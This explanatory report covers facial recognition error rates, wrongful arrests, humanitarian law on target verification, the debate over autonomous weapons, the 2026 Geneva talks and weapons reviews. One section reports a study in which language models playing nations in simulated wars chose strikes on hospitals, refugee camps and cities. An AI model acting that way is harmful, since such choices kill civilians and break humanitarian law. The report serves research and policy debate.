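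Searching a larger database raises the risk of a false alarm for everyone. According to another NIST document, the false alarm rate of a search is about N × m for most algorithms, where N is the number of people in the database and m is the chance that a comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. This approximation holds while N × m is small. If m is one in a million, searching a database of 1,000 people gives a false alarm about once in 1,000 searches, and searching one of 100,000 people gives a false alarm about once in ten.

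### Live cameras in London

London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and officers nearby decide whether to stop anyone the software flags. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment separately. From 6 January to 16 October, the entries total 295 deployments, about 4.65 million faces and about 2,880 alerts, 17 of which the police confirmed as false. The totals are approximate because the figures in some rows are inconsistent.

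That gives a precision of about 99.4%. The police classed roughly 50 of the alerts as true without confirming them. If all of those were wrong, precision would still be close to 98%.

This result differs from the 8% in the first row of the table partly because the cameras wrongly flagged only about one face in 270,000, compared with one in 1,000 in the worked example. Wanted people are rare in a crowd, and the cameras correctly flagged only about one face in 1,600. At a false-alert rate of one in 1,000, the same crowds would have produced some 4,600 false alerts, well over the number of correct ones.

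The police calculate their published false alert rate per face scanned, which makes it look tiny even when a sizeable share of the alerts are wrong. On 3 August, cameras in Cricklewood scanned about 3,500 faces and raised six alerts, one of which flagged the wrong person. The published rate was 0.028%, but about 17% of the alerts were false.

A trial at London railway stations shows how much the base rate matters. The British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces by June, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The group, which campaigns against the cameras, called the trial a failure. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) put the total at more than 500,000 faces by September, still with a single false match and no arrests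 directly from the system. That false alert rate is at least as good as the Met's, but precision was zero in June because the cameras had found no one on the watchlist.

Smaller trials prove less than they may seem to. Immigration officials scanned about 7,500 faces at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 and had no incorrect alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. Their target false alert rate of 0.1% would have produced seven or eight, so the true rate was very probably lower. But a rate of one in 3,000, about 90 times London's, could also easily have produced no errors in a crowd that small.

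The London figures also omit misses, so they can't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. An alert counts as "true" if it correctly identifies someone on the watchlist, whether or not that person's status justified listing them. In 2024–25, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts were true and led to 962 arrests, so more than half of the true alerts ended without an arrest. Watchlists also include people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check that they are obeying a court order.

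### False alerts by ethnicity

The 2026 record does not break down false alerts by ethnicity, so the latest breakdown is in the Met's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people the cameras wrongly flagged were Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. The Met said the sample was very small and any imbalance was not statistically significant.

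The sample is small, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If half the people who passed the cameras had been Black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 18 times. If the real share was lower, chance is even less likely to explain the result. The Met may have used a different comparison.

None of this proves that the software is at fault. A false match needs somebody similar on the watchlist, so a list with many Black men on it will produce more false matches among Black passers-by even if the algorithm treats all faces alike. Location matters too. London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) presents a Green Party politician's finding that more than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations. The Met also relies on a National Physical Laboratory test that it says found no statistically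 significant bias. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that others dispute that reading. Publishing the ethnicity of everyone on the watchlist, and an estimate for everyone scanned, would do much to settle the question.

### Why results get worse outside the laboratory

Live cameras use a high threshold and a fairly short watchlist. Police also search for suspects after a crime, using a still from a shop camera or a phone, and these searches produce different errors. British police ran 252,798 of them in 2024. Their national database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, and the software returns the most similar images for an operator to check. Without a threshold, it returns candidates even when the culprit is not in the database. NIST considers lists without a threshold suitable for investigations in which people review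 the candidates, but recommends a threshold where false alarms must be rare and people seldom intervene.

Photo quality is the most obvious difference between laboratory tests and police use. For its demographic test, NIST searches with images like those on visas, which staff took with a dedicated camera in good lighting, with the subjects' glasses off. Suspects look down, wear hoods and walk past cheap cameras. When police inspectors examined British searches in 2026, they found that some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Poor photographs mainly cause the software to miss the right person, but if it always returns a list of candidates, a miss can put an innocent person at the top.

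Agencies may also run older software than the versions that score best in tests, or choose a different threshold. POST describes 2025 tests in which an algorithm that British police commonly use for searches after a crime gave more false positives for Black and Asian faces. In tests of one British police system at a threshold of 0.8, Black women had the highest false positive rate, 9.9%. POST also cites a 2023 analysis that found no difference between groups. These results can all be correct, because error rates depend on the algorithm and the threshold.

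When face recognition software searches a database of millions of faces, it picks the one most similar to the suspect's, so its wrong matches tend to look like the suspect. A detective or witness who then compares the two photographs will find them much harder to tell apart than photographs of two strangers chosen at random.

### Known wrongful arrests

In the United States, most of the evidence on the consequences of facial recognition searches comes from individual cases. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) cites a Washington Post count of at least eight people wrongfully arrested by January 2025. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests* counts Ms Williams and at least thirteen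 others. The counts probably differ because the sources use different standards for including a case. The OECD's 2026 entry includes a Tennessee grandmother who spent months in jail.

These counts are minimums, because US police often do not have to disclose that they used facial recognition, and a person may never learn that it led to their arrest. The counts also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches American police run or how many arrests follow. Fourteen wrongful arrests would be a very good record for ten million searches but a bad one for a thousand. In Britain the number of searches is public, but there is no matching count of wrongful arrests. POST mentions one wrongful arrest, of an Asian man in January 2026.

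### Mobile Fortify

US immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches 200 million images. It returns the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and shows whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.

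404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes the clearest known failure, based on testimony from a Customs and Border Protection official. Officers twice scanned a woman they had detained during a raid, and the app gave a different wrong name each time. Since two scans of the same person can give different identities, the app's results cannot be the "definitive" determination of immigration status that ICE has called them.

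The size of Mobile Fortify's image bank is a reason for concern, although one case does not give an error rate. London's cameras raise one false alert per 270,000 faces against a watchlist of about 18,000, which implies that two different faces match about once in five billion comparisons. At the same rate per comparison, Mobile Fortify would match about 4% of people who were not in its bank to a stranger. This only illustrates the scale, because the app's threshold may be stricter and a photograph taken at arm's length is usually better than one from a camera on a van.

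The app identifies a person before looking up their immigration status, so an officer who gets the wrong name also gets another person's status, such as a deportation order. Outdated immigration files are a problem here, as they are with ELITE, and better face matching would not fix that.

### Whether people would do better

An error rate is little help in deciding whether to use a system unless it is compared with how well people do the same job. The case for these systems is strongest for live cameras, because no officer can remember 18,000 faces. Without cameras, officers looking for wanted people rely on descriptions, tip-offs and hunches. They would have to stop the wrong person less than once in every 169 attempts to equal the Met's figures. That seems unlikely, although the Met's record has no data on stops made without cameras for comparison.

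Software can also correct people's mistakes. In IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*, a man named Gutiérrez describes how immigration agents in Chicago detained him when he was carrying no identity papers. They photographed his face, and the result showed that he had been telling the truth. Without the software, they might have held him for much longer. The Federation of American Scientists attributes wrongful arrests as much to people as to machines, and the OECD's 2025 entry says that police failed to check alibis. But police might never have considered those suspects without a software search.

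A fair comparison would give both methods the same task. Police could deploy officers on the same streets with the same watchlist, using cameras on randomly chosen days and only briefings and photographs on the others. They would count how many wanted people they found and how many innocent people they stopped. To measure misses, they could add volunteers to the watchlist and count how many walked past undetected. For searches after a crime, researchers could give detectives old cases with a known culprit, let half the detectives use the software, and count how often each group picks an innocent person.

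The best available test of status would be weaker. Reviewers could judge a mix of people the software flagged, people analysts nominated and people neither had picked, without knowing who belonged to which group. This would prevent the software's score from influencing their judgment. The reviewers could still be wrong, so the agency would need to recheck the same names once captured membership records or trials had provided evidence that neither the software nor the analysts had used.

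Any such comparison should also count everyone wrongly selected, because software lets an agency select many more people. Analysts who choose 50 people by hand and get 20% wrong make 10 mistakes, while a program that chooses 5,000 and gets only 5% wrong makes 250. The army's target list in Gaza grew in this way.

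## What does humanitarian law require before a person is attacked?

Humanitarian law prohibits directing attacks at civilians and requires whoever plans an attack to do everything feasible to check the target. A commander who made those checks in good faith but killed a civilian by mistake has usually complied. Skipping the checks may be unlawful even if the target turns out to be a fighter. An error rate alone therefore can't show whether an attack was lawful, because that also depends on what the people behind it knew and could have found out.

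Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, which covers wars between states and military occupation. The United States and Israel have not joined it, and much of today's fighting involves armed groups rather than states. But most of its targeting rules are also customary law, which comes from the consistent practice of states and binds them without a treaty. The ICRC cites a customary rule alongside most of the articles below, and Sari also treats the duty to verify targets as customary.

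### Fighters, civilians and doubt

Under Article 48, armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants and may attack only combatants. Combatants are, broadly, the members of a state's armed forces other than medics and chaplains. The enemy may attack them at any time, even while they are asleep or retreating.

Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". An army may attack a farmer while he is firing a mortar. If he fights only now and then, it may not attack him once he is back in his fields, but it can still arrest him.

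Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities can depend on motive. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them for the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him while he does it. The two thefts would look the same on camera. A landlord whose tenants belong to an armed group does not take a direct part in hostilities by letting rooms and answering calls about the rent.

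The status of members of armed groups is more disputed, because they often wear no uniform and do other work. Under Red Cross guidance from 2009, people whose continuous function in the group is to fight can be attacked at any time while they hold that role, but the group's other helpers count as civilians. The United States takes the broader view that belonging to the group can be enough to make someone a lawful target. A score like Lavender's, which measures resemblance to known members, estimates membership at best. Under the Red Cross guidance, the army would still have to find out what the person does in the group.

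Article 50(1) requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't fix how much doubt that takes. Governments disagree, as Sari shows by comparing their military manuals with the Red Cross commentary on the protocol:

| Source | Standard |
| --- | --- |
| Red Cross commentary | Even slight doubt obliges planners to seek more information |
| France and Spain | Planners need reasonable certainty |
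| Norway | The target must be more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | Only substantial doubt gives the person the benefit |
| United States | Planners need an honest belief in good faith, not "mere speculation" |

Many lawyers reject the Red Cross standard as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage of the attack and the risk that a misidentification would pose, so he considers it a mistake to look for a fixed threshold.

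The choice of standard matters for software that flags people. In the worked example of screening ten million people, only 8% of the flagged names were right. A commander with nothing else to go on could not lawfully attack anyone on that list, even under Norway's standard. A list that is 90% right would pass on average, but it includes people who barely made the cut-off, and the presumption applies to each person separately. Under the American manual, being a male of military age is not enough on its own, so hearing a man's voice on a target's phone can't make someone whose status is in doubt a lawful target.

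### A soldier lays down his rifle

Article 41 prohibits attacks on anyone, even an undoubted fighter, once they are *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight"). This covers prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They stay protected as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

An enemy soldier crossing a yard with a rifle is a lawful target. Suppose he stops, bends his knees and lowers the rifle towards the ground. If he is kneeling to steady his aim, he is still a lawful target. If he lays the rifle down and raises his hands, he has surrendered and nobody may attack him, though he loses that protection if he picks it up again to shoot. All this can happen within seconds while his name, face, uniform and phone stay the same, so a system could identify him correctly and still kill him after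 he has surrendered.

The ICRC uses a similar example to argue that movements with opposite legal meanings can look alike to a sensor. States have never agreed on a single way to surrender, so programmers can't just program a weapon to recognise one gesture. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. Wounded soldiers are no easier to recognise. One may lie unconscious, another may gesture incoherently from pain, and a third may move towards enemy lines looking for a medic.

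Article 40 prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. In the ICRC's view, an army could break this rule by releasing weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury. The risk is greatest with swarms, because they would probably strike many people already out of the fight.

### The duties to verify and to cancel

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to check that the target is lawful. During negotiations on the protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry this duty. Most states now read it more widely, according to Sari. The British manual extends it from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The test is whether a person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. An officer who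 can accept or reject a name on a target list seems to meet this test.

The word "feasible" was a compromise. One ICRC draft would have required planners to "ensure" that they had identified targets correctly, but Britain objected that nobody could guarantee this. Precautions are feasible if they are practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Under New Zealand's manual, commanders are to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable their information is, and how much danger their own troops would face in gathering more. Denmark calls for several types of information, preferably independent of each other.

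The duty to verify a target continues after a person is put on an approved target list. The Danish and Norwegian manuals require current intelligence right up to the attack, and Norway's also requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. If officers know only that a man's phone entered a house some hours ago, they must check further where feasible. In a 2006 case on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court similarly held that the army needs "information which has been most thoroughly verified" about a civilian's identity and activity before attacking him for taking part in hostilities.

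Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must call off or pause an attack once it becomes clear that the target is unlawful or that the attack would be disproportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This duty has little effect unless someone is watching and can still intervene. The ICRC therefore argues that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own, and that autonomous weapons should let their users monitor an operation and shut it down in time.

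### The Red Cross case for a ban

All these duties fall on people. The ICRC therefore argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon must then make the decision when activating it, before knowing whom it will strike. The user must assess every possible strike across the whole area and time in which the weapon is active, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change.

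The ICRC thinks this can work for some objects. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature, and will probably still be one in an hour. A civilian truck that soldiers have requisitioned is a harder case, because it stops being a lawful target when they give it back. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature. It would also require users to limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes, keep the weapons away from civilians, and supervise them as far as feasible.

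A person's status can change far more easily than a warship's. Suppose a commander sends ten drones over a valley for two hours to attack anyone carrying a rifle. When she launches them, everyone with a rifle is an enemy soldier. Then some soldiers are wounded, others try to surrender, and a shepherd arrives with a rifle to protect his flock. Under the ICRC's approach, she must be satisfied before launch that the drones will treat all of them correctly. If each drone made one strike, and each strike had an independent 98% chance of being lawful, the chance that all ten were lawful would be about 82%.

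The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violating humanitarian law. It proposes a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which would probably include weapons that keep learning after activation.

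Landmines are the ICRC's main precedent for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons. States restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, with requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine could stay active. In 1997 most states decided these restrictions were insufficient and banned mines that a person sets off, but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC also points to blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before any army had fielded them. It argues that a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would likewise work best now, while armies still use autonomous weapons mainly against objects.

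This ban would still allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with its crew inside. It also would not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender, or drones that steer themselves towards a person an operator has already picked.

One weakness of the ICRC's argument is that it requires so much certainty. The ICRC wants users to "ensure" that every possible strike complies with the law, a word the protocol's drafters rejected for target verification. The ICRC can reply that it also relies on the ban on attacking civilians, which has no exception for cases where checking was not feasible. But a commander who orders an ordinary attack cannot guarantee the outcome either. The ICRC's stronger point is that such a commander at least knows whom she means to attack.

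### Sari's four elements of verification

Sari agrees that using a machine does not release anyone from their legal duties, but thinks the ICRC focuses on the wrong moment. Article 57 concerns "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean the actual person or object the attack will hit, not a category such as "enemy soldiers" or "rocket launchers". International judges have taken a similar approach. The defence of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeals judges rejected this and required a case-by-case distinction between civilians and combatants.

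If verification concerns an actual person, a user cannot complete it when activating a weapon that will find its own target, because there is nobody yet to verify. The duty continues until the weapon has settled on someone. Sari divides it into four elements. His own examples involve military equipment, but the elements apply to people as follows:

| Element | What it involves for a person | Who could perform it |
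| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Finding out where the person is, what they are doing and what they carry | Analysts before launch, the weapon's sensors afterwards |
| Judging reliability | Deciding how far to trust a face match, a phone location or a blurred image | People set the confidence required, and the weapon applies it |
| Legal characterisation | Deciding whether the person is a fighter, a protected civilian or someone out of the fight | People can define categories in advance, but a person or machine must apply them at the time |
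| Fixing on the individual | Confirming that this is the person to whom the other findings apply | The weapon, unless it sends its data to an operator first |

Sari examines how work is divided between people and machines in two weapons. One is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area to detect radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives at the radar if it finds a match. The drone aborts the attack if the radar stops transmitting. People complete the legal characterisation before launch by deciding that these radars are military objectives. The Harpy does much of the remaining work, but that work is modest because the signal it detects is the feature that defines the target.

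Sari's other example is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise types of target from images. Normally an operator assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and chooses between them. This version would do more of what the duty requires. It would rely on learned visual features, which are only proxies for the legal category, and would have to track the chosen vehicle until impact. If it adjusted its own target profiles, it might begin to change the legal characterisation that people had given it.

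Neither weapon targets people, which limits what the examples can prove. People can settle a radar's legal status before launch because it will rarely change. They can also decide in advance that enemy soldiers are lawful targets, but that decision stops applying to the soldier in the yard when he lays down his rifle and raises his hands. A weapon targeting him would have to detect this and reassess his legal status, whereas with the Harpy, the operators assess legal status themselves.

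Other duties also can't be carried out until there is a target. Weighing the expected civilian harm requires knowing where the strike will land and who is nearby. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon can send its data to a person, which slows the attack. It can weigh the harm itself, although there is wide agreement that current AI can't make such judgements. Or it can abort the attack whenever it detects possible harm to civilians, which makes it much less useful to an army.

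Sari then argues that if only people may make legal assessments, and nobody can verify a target the weapon has not yet found, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, even one used against radars. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC would still allow autonomous weapons against radars and warships. Sari concludes that the ICRC must give up its claim that people can never leave a legal assessment to a machine.

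The ICRC allows machines to perform technical tasks, so it could say that recognising a radar is one of them. Sari answers that matching a signal to a stored profile is itself part of verification, and involves both fact and law. His argument seems stronger. But the proposed ban on targeting people doesn't depend on the categorical claim. It needs only the claim that no weapon can reliably recognise when a person is protected, since on Sari's own account an army could not lawfully leave verification to a weapon that can't do this. If machines became good at recognising surrender and injury, Sari would permit what the ICRC wants to ban permanently.

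### Whether the law requires human judgement or lawful results

Sari is one of several lawyers who hold that the law requires lawful results but leaves open who or what produces them. Tim McFarland, whom Sari cites, finds no explicit requirement that a person rather than software carry out the steps of targeting. William Boothby calls Article 57 "agnostic" on the question. Marco Sassòli accepts that the rules bind only people, but he thinks planners may be far from the attack in time and place if they set the weapon's parameters and make sure it has the information to apply them.

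On this reading, even the presumption of civilian status does not require a human to feel doubt. Sari argues that a weapon gives effect to the presumption if it withholds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level, and that the legal question is whether a reasonable commander would accept that level. Damian Copeland, by contrast, thinks that terms such as "recognise" and "doubt" in some of the rules clearly contemplate human thought, so a state could require people to perform or directly control those functions.

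The practical case for the results view is based on comparing machines with soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry. If a machine wrongly attacked surrendering people half as often as soldiers do, insisting on human judgement would lead to more deaths. In Sari's view, if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine, the duty to do everything feasible still requires them to do so, other things being equal. He makes an exception where their involvement would slow the attack so much that the military advantage almost disappears. Even then, the machine must meet the required level of certainty, and the military benefit must outweigh the likely humanitarian harm.

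That exception conflicts with the ICRC's reading of "feasible". A commander could choose a weapon too fast for anyone to supervise and then argue that supervision was not feasible. The ICRC would reject this argument because, in its view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping a precaution that another weapon would have allowed, and the rules may require the commander to use that other weapon. Sari's exception seems reasonable for an incoming missile, which leaves seconds to respond, but it is much harder to apply to a fighter whom the army has tracked for days and plans to strike at home.

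A results standard also requires a way to measure results. Armies could test how well a machine recognizes surrender by asking volunteers to lay down weapons in different light and weather, then comparing the machine's errors with those of soldiers who watched the same footage. They could not run a similar test for membership of a secret armed group, because they would have no reliable list of members to check the machine's answers against.

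### Language models in simulated conflicts

Researchers can also test whether AI respects the distinction between military and civilian targets when each target's status is known. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated air conflicts with three general-purpose language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Each model controlled all six unnamed nations in 30 of the simulations. The conflicts were set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East and were otherwise identical at the start.

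Each simulation lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each nation received a summary of recent events, wrote out its reasoning and chose three actions from a menu of 30. The menu included diplomatic messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five were against military targets such as airbases, and five were against "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which are lawful targets in some circumstances. The remaining five were against a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a civilian hospital and a residential city.

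| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each simulation involved 252 choices, with six nations each choosing three actions on each of 14 turns. LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target about once in 73 choices, and Gemini-2.5 about once in 280. The 95% confidence intervals for the average number of civilian strikes per simulation are wide, from 2.03 to 4.91 for LLaMA-3.1 and from 0.11 to 1.69 for Gemini-2.5. The difference between these two models was statistically significant, but GPT-4o's average did not differ significantly from either. The region made no clear difference to the number of civilian strikes.

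Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from each strike on a dual-use or civilian target by averaging the deaths in three past attacks of the same kind. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so the models chose strikes with higher expected death tolls as the conflicts went on. The estimates are better for comparing models than for predicting deaths, because three attacks are a very small sample.

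The models sometimes chose a target even though the menu named it as a civilian hospital or a refugee camp, so these were not errors of recognition. In real targeting, identifying the target comes first and is usually harder. A system that behaved like this would fail under the results view however well its sensors worked.

The experiment is still weak evidence about target selection in practice. The models chose sites, not individual people. They played nations, some of which Drinkall had cast as "revisionist" powers, and no human players faced the same choices for comparison. Nobody had adapted the models for military use, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the exact rates are out of date. The nearly fourfold gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is more instructive, because an army's choice of planning model may affect how often its officers have to reject an unlawful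 proposal. Drinkall stresses that only people can break humanitarian law, so responsibility would lie with whoever approved the strike.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments could settle the dispute over human judgement by writing a new treaty. They had an opportunity at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

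Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. They wanted a binding treaty within a year, and more than 100 states had been pushing for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The Guardian attributed the failure to Russian objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States, and activists accused those two countries of blocking stronger language.

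The convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal that nearly all the others support. The new mandate also asks countries to proceed "by consensus", so any of them could block the result in 2028 too. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that people could view it more pessimistically. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026. According to ABC News, Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said that countries had merely put off the problem for two more years.

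The conference agreed on a mandate for further work but did not ban weapons that target people. Shortly before the conference, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that states would deliberate on what could form the basis of a future instrument. The May 2025 version of the experts' rolling text differed from the Red Cross's approach by basing its prohibitions on whether an army could use a weapon lawfully, rather than on whether its targets were people. According to Sari, the June 2026 version also prohibits certain systems and requires the rest to comply with existing law.

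The June text is ambiguous on the question that divides Sari and the ICRC. It calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only be accountable for it. Several delegations also objected that the broader requirement of human judgement and control was too vague and did not clearly reflect existing law.

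Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 because they thought the convention's restrictions were too weak. The number of mine victims has since fallen greatly, according to the ICRC, although the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

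## What does a weapons review examine, and can it judge a system that selects people?

Governments that can't agree on new rules for autonomous weapons still have an older duty to check their weapons before using them. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. This duty applies in peacetime as well as in war, so a review can stop a weapon years before anyone fires it. Reviewing software that produces names is harder, because the danger depends on which population the software searches, what officers do with the names and how fast they arrive.

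### Who has to review weapons

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol. During the drafting, some governments wanted an international body to assess new weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), but the idea won too little support, so each state is responsible for reviewing its own. Most states apparently don't conduct these reviews. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to do so, though the true number may be higher because states usually keep their reviews secret. But Article 36 (2015), a campaign group named after the provision, also told diplomats that compliance was low and that states followed no common standard.

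The United States and Israel are both outside the protocol. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy but has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that legal reviews are the best way for a state to make sure it uses only lawful means of warfare, but it did not accept a duty to conduct them. Both countries still have practical reasons to conduct reviews, because other rules forbid them to use unlawful weapons and an early review can save them from paying for a weapon they could never use. Goussac and Liivoja, in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026), add that military AI has no international inspection regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, so national reviews are the main way for a state to show others that its systems can be used lawfully.

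There is less evidence about Israel than about the United States. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE says that the United States reviews weapons "unlike Israel", but Buchan says that both countries do, as do Goussac and Liivoja. The Israeli statement that Buchan quotes praises reviews but doesn't describe how Israel conducts them. Membership of the protocol is a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons. In a United Nations transcript from the 2026 talks, a delegate observed that some states outside the protocol have effective reviews while some inside it have none.

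Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions may provide a second legal basis for reviews. Parties to the Conventions, including the United States and Israel, undertake to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan argues, as do Goussac and Liivoja, that a state can't do this if it fields a weapon without checking it. Buchan considers this duty narrower than Article 36, because it starts later in a weapon's development and concerns only humanitarian law. Goussac and Liivoja point out that it is also broader, because it isn't limited to a "weapon, means or method" or to the period before first use. It therefore suits software that changes after an army has started using it.

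### How a review proceeds

A 2006 ICRC guide sets out the usual order of a weapons review. This order can be illustrated with one of Buchan's examples, an uncrewed vehicle that uses pre-programmed criteria to select targets and attack them with a machine gun.

The reviewer starts with a description of the weapon, including how it injures people, which targets it is meant for and how troops expect to use it. The review covers only normal or expected use. The reviewer doesn't have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

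The reviewer next checks the bans on specific weapons, such as poison, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. The vehicle would fail if it fired bullets that expand in the body, but no treaty bans weapons that select their own human targets. The vehicle would fail at this step under the ban on targeting people proposed in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), and the reviewer would not have to decide how accurate it must be.

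If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules and asks whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects. Whether an attack is proportionate depends mostly on circumstances that only the commander at the time can judge, so the reviewer asks whether the weapon could comply with the proportionality rule in foreseeable situations. The ICRC says the reviewer should also consider "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience", a phrase from older treaties. Buchan thinks state practice does not support treating this as a separate test.

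The reviewer then examines evidence such as the targeting mechanism's accuracy and failure rate, and should be able to order more tests. In Buchan's example, the vehicle distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but does much worse at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather.

Finally, the reviewer can approve the weapon, refuse it, ask for changes or attach conditions. Any conditions go into the orders that tell troops when they may use the weapon. The vehicle's commanders would receive a checklist of speeds, terrain and weather. In the ICRC's view, a refusal should halt the project as a matter of law.

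The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* describes how Britain reviewed weapons in 2016. Three military lawyers, one each from the navy, army and air force, worked in a defence think tank outside those services' chains of command. They reviewed a weapon when the ministry committed money to developing a capability, when it committed to buying a particular item, and when the item entered service. One lawyer followed the project and received the trial results, including live firings and computer modelling. The procurement team checked that lawyer's understanding of the technology, and a second lawyer had to sign the advice. For urgent purchases, the lawyers could advise orally first and write the full review later. If they decided an item such as a new radio needed no review, they recorded that decision.

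This procedure gives lawyers a say before most of the money is spent, and the second signature guards against one person's mistake. But the lawyers work for the ministry that wants the weapon, and outsiders can't check their conclusions because reviews contain classified material. Article 36 does not require states to publish reviews.

### What AI makes harder

Goussac and Liivoja identify four difficulties, one of which is the breadth of military AI, a set of techniques that armies apply to many tasks. Whether a given program is lawful depends less on its design than on how an army uses it. A simple yes or no is therefore of little use to commanders, and the reviewer has to state the conditions under which they may use the program. The reviewer also has to consider a wider range of law, which may include human rights law if the army uses the program outside armed conflict.

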